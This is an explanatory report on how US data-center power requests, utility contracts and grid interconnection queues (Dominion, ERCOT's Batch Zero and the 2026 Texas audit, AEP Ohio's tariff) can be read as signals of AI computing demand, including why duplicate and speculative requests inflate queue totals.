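# Data-center power contracts and grid connection queues as signals of AI compute demand

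## How a data center gets its power, and what the records can show

A data center is a building or campus that houses many computers. The largest now under construction in the United States are for artificial intelligence (AI), and a single campus can draw as much electricity as all the homes in a large city. Few utilities have that much power to spare at any one location. The developer has to request it, wait while engineers study the request, sign contracts, and wait again while the utility builds lines and substations. These steps happen years before the campus reaches full use, and many leave a record, such as an entry in an interconnection queue (the list of customers waiting to connect to the grid), a contract submitted to a state regulator, or a total given on a utility's earnings call.

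AI companies seldom publish how much computing they plan to buy, so researchers and investors look for early signs of it in power records. The reliability of a record depends on the stage of the process it comes from. For example, a 500-megawatt entry may represent a developer's speculative plan or a half-built campus with a signed contract.

### Units

Power is the rate at which a site uses energy. Utilities measure it in megawatts (MW, a million watts) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). That publication announced a database that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits.

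Cooling and other equipment use some of a data center's power. Facility power, the draw of the whole site, is typically about 1.3 times IT power, the part that goes to the computing equipment. At that ratio, a 1 GW campus has roughly 770 MW for computing, and mistaking a facility figure for an IT figure overstates the computing power by about 30%.

Load factor is average draw divided by peak draw. A site that peaks at 100 MW and averages 80 MW has a load factor of 80%. Lawmakers have used a high load factor to identify data-center-type customers. A 2026 Maryland bill would cover customers of at least 25 MW with a load factor above 80%, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026).

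A data center can draw power steadily without using its full capacity. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), a study from the electricity research institute EPRI, puts the nominal IT capacity of US data centers in 2024 at 35 to 44 GW and their electricity use at 177 to 192 terawatt-hours. That use averages 20 to 22 GW over the year, or around half the nominal IT capacity, even though it includes cooling.

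### Who handles a request

A developer normally starts with the local utility, which owns the wires near the site and will handle the billing. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the regional high-voltage system, plans its expansion and balances supply and demand. ERCOT does this for most of Texas, and PJM for the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. State commissions regulate the utilities and typically approve their contracts with very large customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission.

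A grid operator often learns of a new data center from a utility rather than from the data center itself. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), either a customer applies to PJM for new transmission service, or an existing wholesale customer, such as a utility, notifies PJM that it is adding load and amends its agreement. In June 2026, FERC objected that PJM's tariff, its rulebook of terms and prices, lacked application and study procedures for large loads, meaning single customers big enough to need their own grid study. FERC sent similar orders to all six regional operators under its jurisdiction and gave them 60 days to justify or revise their rules, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). ERCOT, the Texas operator, is not among the six and follows state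 rules.

The threshold for a "large" load varies by jurisdiction. FERC proposed 50 MW for PJM. Texas law sets the threshold at 75 MW and Oregon law at 20 MW (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*). A 60 MW data center is therefore a large load in Oregon but not in Texas, so totals from different places cannot simply be added up.

### The ladder of commitment

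A developer goes through seven steps to get power for a data center: inquiry, formal request, engineering study, signed agreement, construction, energizing and ramp-up to full use. The developer has more money at stake at each step. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the large data center market of northern Virginia, has documented its version of this process unusually well. The head of its data center practice described the contracts in a letter to PJM's forecasters (Blackwell, 2026).

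In an inquiry, a developer asks how much power a utility could supply at a site and by when. Inquiries cost almost nothing, and the developer may send the same one to several utilities because it does not yet know where it could build soonest. This step has no standard length and is normally not public. Inquiries can still raise the totals, because many utilities treat speculative ones as formal applications, according to Powell and colleagues.

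A formal request takes some preparation and a little money. Dominion asks for an engineered site plan and proof that the developer controls the land. A 2025 Texas law requires site control, a study fee of at least $100,000, and disclosure of any substantially similar request in the state. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, charges a nonrefundable $10,000 application fee, plus a study deposit of $100,000 that can rise to $300,000.

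These sums are tiny compared with the cost of the project. Epoch AI estimates the typical capital cost of a frontier AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, a 75 MW site costs over $2 billion, and the Texas minimum fee is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. At this step, the public gets at best a regional total and can seldom learn which projects are in it, who owns them, or where they are.

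In the engineering study, engineers model the grid at peak demand with the new customer connected, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate the cost of the upgrades. At Dominion, the customer signs an engineering letter of authorization, pays a $250,000 deposit and waits 9 to 12 months. The customer then receives a list of the infrastructure it needs, an estimated cost and an estimated date for power, but is not obliged to proceed.

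Other places have struggled to keep to any such schedule. Texas RE, the state's regional reliability body, says in *Large Load Development* that ERCOT studied requests one at a time until there were too many to handle that way. Regulators approved group studies in June 2026, and the first group, Batch Zero, was due to start in July. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* that projects in Batch Zero will share the grid's existing capacity, while those in later batches may wait years for new transmission.

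Withdrawing becomes expensive once a customer signs an agreement with the utility, so this is when power becomes contracted in the strict sense that the buyer must pay to abandon it. Dominion's customers have 90 days after the study to request a construction letter and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. Dominion reserves capacity for customers that sign. In return, they must repay whatever Dominion has spent if they pull out before the power is on. They must also put down deposits for equipment with long delivery times, which Dominion refunds when it energizes the site, typically three years after the order.

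State rules can require a much larger commitment. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission describes a 2025 Maryland bill that died in committee but closely resembled the most comprehensive tariffs that commissions elsewhere have approved. The bill would have given a customer up to four years to reach its full contracted capacity and bound it for at least 20 years after that. The customer would have paid for at least 90% of the contracted capacity whether or not it used it, and posted collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole term. Few developers could accept these terms without a tenant or a wealthy parent company.

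Where a state commission has to approve such a contract, the case leaves a public file, although the name on it may mean little to an outsider. The contract for Facebook that New Mexico's commission approved in 2016 ran through a subsidiary called Greater Kudu LLC. More often the public sees only a utility's total, and totals can mix the rungs. Blackwell broke down Dominion's 47 GW as of July 2025:

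| Contract with Dominion | Capacity (GW) | Customer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | 30.1 | Has paid for a study and may walk away |
| Construction letter | 7.1 | Owes Dominion's costs if it cancels |
| Electric service agreement | 9.8 | Has a connection, or is about to get one |

Almost two-thirds of the total was at the lowest of these levels. Yet *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) called the whole pipeline "contracted." By then, the pipeline had grown from about 48 GW to more than 53 GW.

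Outsiders can check construction better than any other step. Developers need permits, and satellite images show a large site's chillers and cooling towers, which Epoch AI uses to estimate its capacity. Most of the money is also spent at this step, with Epoch AI attributing $30 billion of a typical $44 billion cost per gigawatt of server power to IT hardware. Powell and colleagues say a data center takes 6 to 12 months to design and build, while the transmission projects that serve it take 5 to 10 years. Very large sites take longer to build. Those in Epoch AI's database take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, though some of these figures rely on projected dates.

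A Dominion customer signs an electric service agreement before its site is energized, meaning that it can draw power for the first time. The agreement sets the customer's contracted capacity, collateral and tariff. Large campuses are energized in stages, and companies do not always say when each stage is due. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would reach full operation 18 months after its first phase.

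The last stage is ramp-up, when the operator fills the halls with working machines. Dominion's customers used to take four or five years to grow into their capacity, but chief executive Robert Blue has said it now takes closer to two or three, according to Bisnow's *Dominion Energy Will Connect 15 New Data Centers In Virginia This Year*. Utilities meter every site but rarely publish the readings for a single customer. A combined figure is available for Dominion, whose data centers drew 4 GW at the system's peak in 2025, about 40% of the 9.8 GW in their service agreements. Some of that gap will close as sites fill up, but Blackwell considers a lasting difference between contracted capacity and actual demand normal.

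Dominion's figures add up to a rough timeline. A project that entered the engineering study at the start of 2026 would get power between late 2029 and mid-2030 and reach full use between late 2031 and mid-2033.

### The older queue of power plants

Press reports about "the interconnection queue" often refer to a different list, the power plants waiting to sell electricity into the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the process. The grid operator studies how a proposed plant would affect the system and quotes a price for upgrades. If the developer stays in the queue, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes again before the two sign an agreement. The median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they filed since 2000.

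That 72% is not a sound estimate for data centers. Power plants have long gone through a standard process, whereas utilities have mostly handled large customers case by case, and operators such as ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool have only recently built formal queues for them. Utilities also have a basic obligation to serve customers, but not generators. A data center can go almost anywhere with electricity and a fast internet connection, while a power plant has to go where its fuel, wind or sun is. Data center developers can therefore more easily file for one project in several places, so the dropout rate among customers could well be higher.

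PJM's formal queue holds requests to connect generators and private transmission lines, as well as requests for long-term transmission service. When a utility adds a data center to its existing service, PJM learns of it through the separate notice described above. Headlines about gigawatts stuck in PJM's queue are therefore usually about supply. The backlog may help explain why data centers wait for power, but it does not measure their demand.

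### Why power could be an early signal

On Dominion's schedule, a customer has to commit to power about three years before it can switch anything on, while most of the spending on chips can wait until much later. A power agreement can therefore reveal a plan well before hardware orders do. The earliest steps toward a grid connection give the longest warning but also cost the least, which is why Blanford and colleagues advise treating announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline and not as a forecast of near-term peak demand.

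Some projects skip most of the steps in the grid connection process. When xAI's data center in Memphis started up in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, and the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site, according to Works in Progress. In Texas, facilities with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, Utility Dive reported.

For the projects that do appear, a reader still has to judge whether the request is real. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that ERCOT's queue had reached 474 GW by August 2026, when the governor ordered an audit and a pause on new data center connections. As of late 2025, the most power ERCOT's customers had ever drawn at once was 85.9 GW.

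A large power contract or grid connection request may not be for AI. Factories, vehicle charging stations and hydrogen plants can also be large loads, and many data centers do ordinary cloud computing or mine cryptocurrency.

The capacity, collateral and tariff in a service agreement do not show whether a data center will use its power for training, the long computation that produces a new model, or for running finished models for users. Much the same chips can do either job, and a company can switch them from one to the other after the power is on.

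## The Texas queue: what 474 gigawatts of requests consists of

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has the largest interconnection queue in the United States. Its 474 GW of requests are more than five times the grid's record peak demand, which ERCOT (2026) unofficially put at 91.1 GW on July 22.

Data centers account for about 90% of the requested power, or 427 GW. That would power about 330 GW of computing equipment at the typical ratio of facility to IT power, at least seven times the nominal capacity EPRI estimated for all US data centers in 2024. Building all these data centers would cost nearly $13 trillion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. Companies seem very unlikely to spend that much in one state, and most of the requests are at a very early stage.

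### How the queue grew

The queue changed little until mid-2024. ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2024) shows 42.5 GW in August 2023 and 47.9 GW in July 2024. The queue then grew about tenfold in two years.

| Date | Requests (GW) | Share from data centers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 48 | – |
| End of 2024 | 63 | – |
| June 2025 | 156 | – |
| November–December 2025 | 226 | 73% or 77% |
| Late May 2026 | 438 | Nearly 89% |
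| June 2026 | 474 | About 90% |

The June 2025 figure comes from White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025), a chart of ERCOT data. ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) shows a higher total, about 239 GW, by late December 2025.

The largest jump came in March 2026, when developers filed 137 new requests for about 140 GW, an average of about 1 GW each. These figures come from LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's queue reports. A month earlier, ERCOT had told its board that it planned to replace its study process (Billo 2026, *ERCOT Large Load Batch Study Update*). Some developers may have hurried to file before the rules changed, although the timing is the only evidence for this.

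The 474 GW figure dates from June. ERCOT's chief executive presented it to a state senate committee on July 29 (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*), but most press reports date it to August, when the governor cited it in a letter.

The totals are not perfectly comparable. The June 2025 chart covers requests through 2030, while ERCOT's April 2026 report covers them through 2033, so part of the growth may come from the longer horizon. The April total of 445.8 GW is also higher than the 438 GW that ERCOT gave its board for late May, possibly because the April figure includes 9.1 GW of projects that already had permission to draw power.

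Reports also differ on what share of the queue is data centers. For late 2025, Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* gives 72.9% for data centers, 8.8% for cryptocurrency mines and 1.2% for sites that mix the two. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts data centers at 77% of a queue of the same size. The nearly 89% figure for June 2026 comes from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, and the 90% figure comes from Vegas's presentation.

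Some of the apparent rise in data centers' share from 73% to 90% could reflect a change in how people count cryptocurrency mines. If the later figures don't count mines as data centers, other requests fell from about 61 GW to 47 GW while the queue doubled. If they do, other requests grew from about 39 GW to 47 GW, which seems more plausible. Either way, data centers supplied nearly all of the growth. The records do not separate AI data centers from ordinary cloud computing.

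### What stage the requests had reached

ERCOT sorts requests by how far they have got. ERCOT (2026) gave this breakdown in its monthly report for April:

- 321 GW, or 72% of the total, had no studies submitted.
- 93.7 GW had studies under ERCOT's review.
- 22 GW had met the interconnection requirements in Section 9.5 of ERCOT's planning rules.
- 3.2 GW had approval to energize but was not operating.
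- 5.9 GW was energized and in use.

ERCOT knows very little about the projects without studies. Jeff Billo, its vice president for interconnection, told the board in June that these projects still made up more than 300 GW of the queue. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reported that for many of them ERCOT had only the requested megawatts, the timing and a rough location. Some had no confirmed grid connection point.

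Billo said some of these requests might be speculative and others might be waiting for a utility to get to them. A developer with land, money and a tenant can spend months in this category because its utility has a backlog.

The "no studies submitted" category also includes some power that engineers have already studied. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), when ERCOT approves only part of the power a project requested, it moves the rest back to this category until someone finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels. For example, if a developer requests 800 MW and ERCOT approves 300 MW, the other 500 MW goes back among the least advanced requests, even though the developer may want it just as much.

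Utilities' totals can look much firmer than ERCOT's. American Electric Power, which owns one of the state's large utilities, reported in its first-quarter results that AEP Texas had 41 GW of "contracted" new demand through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier. Data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, made up 88% of it. The 41 GW is almost twice the 22 GW that had met ERCOT's Section 9.5 requirements across its whole territory as of April. AEP Texas asks customers for proof of financial capability and upfront construction funding, so a contract shows some commitment, but a customer can sign one well before ERCOT clears its project.

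### Why ERCOT stopped studying projects one at a time

Under the old process, the utility that owned the local transmission lines studied each project separately, and ERCOT then reviewed it in isolation. ERCOT designed the process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* (2026).

The difficulty was that nearby projects compete for the same lines. Suppose an area has room for another 600 MW, and projects A and B each want 400 MW there. Engineers who study either project alone will find enough room. If they assume A goes ahead, they will conclude that B needs a new line. If A then withdraws, B no longer needs the line, and the engineers have to redo their work.

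With hundreds of projects, such changes happen constantly. *ERCOT's proposed Batch Zero process* (Mondaq) describes the consequences as repeated restudies, backlogs and poor coordination between utilities. Speculative requests made this worse, because a project that would never be built could still change the study results for its neighbors.

### How Batch Zero works

In Batch Zero, ERCOT models many projects together, works out how much new demand each part of the grid can reliably serve, and identifies the lines and substations it would need to serve more. Data Center Frontier describes ERCOT as the first independent grid operator in the country to do this for large customers. Batch Zero is a one-time transition, and ERCOT plans to hold regular batches afterward.

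Only projects of at least 75 MW could enter, and each needed a qualifying engineering study by July 10, 2026. ERCOT allowed no extensions. Most projects also had to submit a dynamic model by then, which engineers use to simulate how a site would respond to a problem on the grid. Large data centers can disconnect almost instantly when the voltage dips, and ERCOT reported in June that four groups of large customers could together cause a sudden loss of more than 3.2 GW of demand.

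Developers then had until July 24 to complete a package of evidence, including proof that they controlled their sites, and to post financial security. If ERCOT moves a project from the more advanced class to the less advanced one, the developer must raise its security to $50,000 per megawatt. For a 1 GW campus, that is $50 million, less than 0.2% of the typical cost of building it.

ERCOT puts each project in one of three classes:

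- **Base load** consists of projects that are already energized or are far enough along to meet stricter requirements. (The term has nothing to do with its usual meaning, power plants that run around the clock.) ERCOT also includes these projects in its demand forecast.
- **Studied load**, which ERCOT also calls allocated load, consists of projects that have a study but must compete for the capacity that is left.
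- **Excluded load** has to wait for a later batch.

The preliminary figures that Vegas presented were as follows:

| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The projects that appear eligible total about 205 GW, more than twice the grid's record peak. Bracewell (2026), a law firm, described this as the amount developers had submitted for Batch Zero. ERCOT said only that these projects appeared eligible and that it had not yet reviewed their applications.

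The five rows add up to 498 GW, 24 GW more than the total in the same presentation. Vegas's slides do not explain the gap, but the larger figure is about a month newer, so later requests could account for it.

Projects in the base-load row, which are more advanced, average about 430 MW, while those in the studied-load row average about 900 MW. If the more advanced projects are also older, as seems likely, the typical Texas request has roughly doubled in size.

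ERCOT will calculate how many megawatts each studied project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer that wants 1 GW in 2028 might get 200 MW that year and the rest in 2031. Developers will also learn what they have to pay toward new equipment. These allocations could be more useful than the queue itself for predicting AI computing capacity, because together with the base loads they would set a rough limit on how much power the projects in Batch Zero can take from the grid each year. Companies could still add their own generators.

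ERCOT was supposed to deliver the results by April 9, 2027. It will miss that date because of an order from the governor.

### The August 2026 pause and audit

On August 3, 2026, four days before ERCOT was due to tell utilities how it had classified their projects, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid. In a letter, he told regulators to find out who owned the projects, what public incentives they received and how much power and water they would use. He also asked about cooling, on-site generation and measures to limit the effects on nearby communities. He wrote that any project that violated state requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid," as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*.

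The governor said the aim was to keep the grid stable and reliable. In the letter, the governor also complained that some data centers had not complied with a recent state survey of their water and power use.

ERCOT stopped the classification the same day and paused final approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Smaller data centers and other large customers, such as factories, could still connect. ERCOT (2026) told the state utility commission on August 20 that the pause was holding up 17 large projects that had finished every other step. They would eventually draw up to 6.6 GW, more than all the large loads ERCOT had listed as energized in April.

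ERCOT divided the work into two reviews, which is why reports disagree about how many projects the audit covers. The first checks whether the large projects in Batch Zero, about 300 according to Utility Dive (2026), meet its entry rules. The second surveys effects on communities and covers those projects plus data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 of these smaller sites, with a combined demand of about 8.8 GW. Adding them to the large projects gives the "more than 400" that Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*.

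Neither review covers most of the queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) described the governor's order as applying to every data center request in the state, but ERCOT's plan leaves out the 362 large projects, totaling 294 GW, that failed to qualify for Batch Zero. Less is known about these projects than about any others in the queue, and the audit will not show how many are real.

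For the projects it does cover, the eligibility check is fairly demanding. Developers had already sworn that they met the entry rules, and ERCOT can now ask for the documents behind those statements. Depending on the type of project, these may include:

- purchase orders and delivery schedules for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive
- signed contracts with builders
- proof that the developer has told the utility to start construction
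- a binding contract with the company that will use the power, if that is not the developer

ERCOT may also inspect sites that are due to be energized before April 2027. Developers can explain any inconsistencies, but ERCOT will disqualify those that fail the check or do not respond.

The contract with the end user would be the most informative document for estimating AI demand, because it would show that a developer has a tenant. But ERCOT plans to summarize its findings in a report, which might reveal only how many projects passed.

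On September 3, ERCOT sent utilities its provisional classifications. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warned that projects could still lose their places if they failed the audit or did not fix their technical data. ERCOT planned to spend October and November on follow-up questions and to file both reports by December 10, a week before the commission's December 17 meeting.

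As of December 1, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page listed the forms and instructions for the eligibility check but no results, and still described the check as a step projects must complete before their final classification.

The delay has also pushed back the larger study. Chad Seely, ERCOT's general counsel, told the commission in August that the results would not be ready by April 9, 2027, and gave no new date. According to Data Center Frontier, ERCOT was aiming to start the next batch around June 2027 and to finish the Batch Zero transmission plan that fall.

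When the December report appears, the reasons for disqualification will matter more than the number of projects disqualified. A developer could fail because it has no tenant or has ordered no equipment, which would be good evidence that its project was not ready. It could also fail because of a missing signature or a late reply.

### How much survives each stage

The table below combines ERCOT's July figures for Batch Zero with its April figures for sites that had permission to draw power. Each row is a subset of the one above it, apart from small discrepancies because the figures are from different months.

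| Stage reached | Capacity (GW) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 498 | July 2026 |
| Qualifying study | About 225 | July 2026 |
| Eligible for Batch Zero | About 205 | July 2026 |
| Eligible as base load | 65 to 90 | July 2026 |
| Approved to energize | 9.1 | April 2026 |
| Observed in use | 5.9 | April 2026 |

More than half of the requested power did not have a qualifying study by July 10. Those projects were not far advanced, but they were not necessarily speculative. In April, only about 125 GW had a study that ERCOT had approved or was reviewing, even counting sites already in use. By July, about 225 GW had a qualifying study. Much of the extra 100 GW probably came from projects that had appeared to have no study three months earlier, and still more might have qualified under a later deadline. At least some of the excluded developers wanted to get in, since they asked ERCOT to waive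 the study requirement for 21 requests. ERCOT does not plan to advance any of those requests.

Having a study is also weak evidence that a project will be built, since a developer can cheaply pay for studies in several places.

The 20 GW without a dynamic model is harder to interpret. Some of those developers may have given up, while others may not have chosen their equipment yet or found engineers to do the modeling in time. Even developers that submitted models had difficulty. ERCOT had reviewed 290 models by August and found only about 18% acceptable on the first attempt.

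The drop from 205 GW to between 65 and 90 GW is different because the other projects are still in Batch Zero, where they are less advanced and have to share the remaining capacity. If ERCOT later gives them less power than they requested, it will be because transmission is short, and their developers may still want the full amount.

Much of the next drop, to 9.1 GW, occurs because many base-load projects are still under construction or plan to connect in later years. ERCOT expected six large loads with about 2 GW of demand to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, and up to 17 more, with 6.9 GW, in the second. The pause has widened the gap. If ERCOT had approved the 17 projects that were waiting in August, the total would have risen to almost 16 GW, although those sites would have taken about five years to reach full demand.

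Even the 5.9 GW in use is higher than what these customers draw at any one time, because ERCOT calculates it by adding up the highest demand ever recorded at each site. ERCOT's February status update reports that, in a single month, customers approved to draw 8.9 GW reached a combined peak of 3.8 GW, about 43% of the approved amount. As at Dominion, the unused capacity does not mean that the projects have failed. Some of these customers are not data centers, so 3.8 GW is an upper limit on what large data centers were drawing from the Texas grid at that peak.

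## Duplicate and speculative requests: why they are filed and how many survive a price

Developers outside Texas have also requested far more power than they could use. In *Fools Gold*, the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes new gas plants, counted more than 700 GW of data center inquiries disclosed by two dozen US utilities. It expected about 10 GW of data centers to come online in 2025. At that pace, the inquiries would take 70 years to build. Powell and colleagues report that some analysts think there may be ten times as many requests as there will be data centers.

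### Why developers file more than once

Developers lose money while they wait for power, and they can't easily tell which utility will be quickest. Jason Carolan of the data center developer Flexential told Latitude Media in 2025 that a couple of years earlier, his company could get electricity almost anywhere in the country within a year, but now it was asking utilities for their plans five to seven years ahead. Flexential often talks to several power providers at once to see which request will work out first.

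Developers file duplicate requests because each one raises their chance of getting power on time. Suppose each utility has a 30% chance of delivering on schedule, and the chances are independent. Filing with three utilities raises the developer's chance to 66%, and filing with five raises it to 83%. The fifth request adds only about 7 percentage points. In reality, extra requests help less than this because the chances are not independent, since a national transformer shortage could delay every site. But they are still worth filing, because the minimum Texas study fee is tiny compared with the cost of a campus.

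Powell and colleagues call this behavior rational and note that developers face few penalties for it unless utilities require nonrefundable deposits or something similar. The extra requests also lengthen the queues, which gives every developer more reason to file elsewhere as well.

### Duplicates, speculators and oversized requests

A duplicate request is one of several that a developer files in different places for a single data center. In St. John's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, said developers may approach "five or more utilities" about one project. If all five plan for the project, they will build far too much. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in August 2026 that utilities, grid operators and regulators all know the queues are inflated,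 but that public debate treats them as a preview of what is coming (Broadband Breakfast, *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, 2026).

Duplication can also start with the companies that will use the computers. If a cloud company wants 500 MW and asks four developers for offers, each might request 500 MW for its own site. The queues would then contain 2 GW of requests for a 500 MW need, even though no developer had filed twice. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Latitude Media that tech companies also receive offers for the same project several times over and take a while to notice.

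A speculative request comes from a developer who lacks a tenant, a site or financing. Many of these developers hope to secure land and a grid connection, then sell or lease the site to a company that needs both. 451 Research counted at least 50 US developers that were planning data centers of more than 50 MW but had few or none in operation. The Sierra Club reported that these developers accounted for nearly a third of the capacity in 451 Research's database.

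A project with inexperienced backers may be more likely to fail, but it isn't necessarily speculative. In *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place* (Levy, 2025), Igal Feibush, who runs a data center developer in Pennsylvania, says he expects the vast majority of projects to drop out because many of their backers are new to the business. A speculative project can also become real as soon as its developer signs a tenant, though its entry in the queue may not change.

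The third source of inflation is genuine projects whose developers request more power than the sites will draw. Dominion's data centers and large customers in Texas have peaked at only about 40% of their contracted or approved capacity, partly because new sites take years to fill. But developers also have reason to request extra capacity, since it leaves room to expand and a developer that requests too little may have to go through the process again.

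The utility American Electric Power (AEP) adjusted for duplicate and speculative requests in documents for PJM's demand forecast. It started with roughly 35 GW of requests in Ohio and kept only those from customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign. It then counted only 60% of the capacity those customers requested, because that was the minimum they would have to pay for under the rules at the time.

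### Why nobody can count the duplicates

To count duplicates, someone would have to compare the names, sites and tenants in many utilities' records. PJM told Levy that developers often refuse to tell a utility whether they have filed elsewhere because they don't want competitors to know. Developers also ask utilities and local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Utilities don't share their lists with one another, and Koomey knew of no public national or regional database. Joe Bowring, who heads the independent market monitor for PJM, said "nobody really knows" the extent of speculation and double-counting in forecasts.

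Brian Fitzsimons, chief executive of GridUnity, which makes software for managing connection requests, told Latitude Media that nearly 30% of the 2024 applications to one of the largest US utilities had been canceled. In the Interconnection.fyi database, 162 of 521 public requests since 1996, or 31%, had been withdrawn.

Both figures probably understate the problem. A developer that pays nothing to stay in a queue has no reason to withdraw a duplicate until it has power somewhere else, so recent requests have had little time to fail. The database also covers only places with public records, and some withdrawn and completed projects have disappeared from those records. At least one utility, NV Energy in Nevada, is far more pessimistic and assumes that only 15% of data center customers without firm contracts will ever come online, according to the Sierra Club.

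Disclosure rules could help, but the one in Texas has a large gap. Senate Bill 6, the state's 2025 large-load law, requires developers to disclose substantially similar requests only within Texas. A developer that also files in Ohio and Virginia doesn't have to disclose those requests. The rule also doesn't seem designed to catch duplicate requests from several developers competing for one tenant.

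The Texas disclosures are also hard to check. For Batch Zero, ERCOT listed documents it could request to verify most entry requirements, but none for the disclosure of similar requests.

### A model of the inflation

A short formula shows how these problems combine:

**Expected load = Q × (1 − s) × c × r ÷ k**

- Q is the total power requested in the queue.
- s is the share of that power that comes from speculative requests.
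- k is the average number of requests filed for each genuine project.
- c is the share of genuine projects that developers complete.
- r is the share of the requested power that a completed project draws.

If half of the 474 GW in the Texas queue is speculative, 237 GW remains. If developers also file three requests for each genuine project, that 237 GW represents only 79 GW of distinct projects. If they complete 60% of these, they would build 47 GW, and if the finished sites draw 70% of what they requested, the load would be about 33 GW, or 7% of the queue.

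These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured s or k. The table shows how much the answer depends on s and k, with c and r unchanged.

| Speculative share (s) | 2 requests per project | 3 requests per project | 5 requests per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 GW | 46 GW | 28 GW |
| 50% | 50 GW | 33 GW | 20 GW |
| 70% | 30 GW | 20 GW | 12 GW |

The highest estimate is almost six times the lowest, though no input in the table is absurd. Even the lowest, 12 GW, is about three times the 3.8 GW that large customers in Texas were drawing at their combined peak in early 2026. So the queue could point to very fast growth even if it is almost entirely inflated. The formula ignores the supply of AI chips, which also limits growth.

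The number of requests per project means something slightly different for one state than for the whole country. If a developer files three requests for one project in Texas and the project goes ahead, one of them will become a Texas data center. If it files one each in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, the Texas queue contains no duplicates, but the project has only about a one-in-three chance of being built there. The expected load per Texas request is the same in both cases, but the second is harder to predict because a change in Ohio's rules could send many projects to Texas at once.

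The model also assumes that speculative requests never lead to data centers, but some speculators will find tenants. These requests add to total demand only if the tenant had no other plan to build. Otherwise, the speculator's site replaces a request the tenant would have made elsewhere.

More fundamentally, observers see only the product of these numbers. If a 474 GW queue eventually produced 33 GW of load, a 50% speculative share with three requests per project would fit that result as well as a 75% share with one and a half requests per project. Separating the causes requires evidence of how developers behave when a request becomes expensive.

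### What happened when AEP Ohio raised the price

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, has run the closest thing to an experiment. It stopped accepting new data center connections in March 2023 and kept the moratorium in place for 28 months, according to The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026). Tomich (2026) reported in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that 50 customers were interested in a total of 30 GW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, by the summer of 2025.

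Ohio's utility commission approved a new AEP Ohio tariff for data centers on July 9, 2025. The commission said that AEP Ohio would have to build a great deal of transmission for data centers and that the tariff would protect other customers (PUCO, 2025). The tariff took effect two weeks later and applies to new data centers and expansions of at least 25 MW. Developers cannot avoid it by splitting a project into smaller buildings at one location.

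AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* describes a process that gets much more expensive at each stage. A developer must first own, lease or have an option to buy the land, and specify the site's final demand and how quickly it will grow. It then pays for a study, which costs $10,000 for the smallest sites and $100,000 for those of 100 MW or more. A developer that doesn't pay within 45 days loses its place.

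After the study, the developer has 60 days to sign two documents. One makes it repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if it cancels before the connection is ready or delays the project by more than a year. The other is an electric service agreement, and this is where the big money is:

- **Term.** The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years, plus eight more years.
- **Ramp-up.** The contracted capacity must be at least 50% of the final amount in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.
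- **Minimum charge.** Each month the customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, whether or not it uses it. The share is lower for sites under about 117 MW and falls to 60% for the smallest. A customer whose demand has recently been higher than its contract may owe more.
- **Collateral.** The customer must put up half of the minimum charges for the whole term. Customers are exempt if they have strong credit ratings and hold more than ten times the required collateral in cash.
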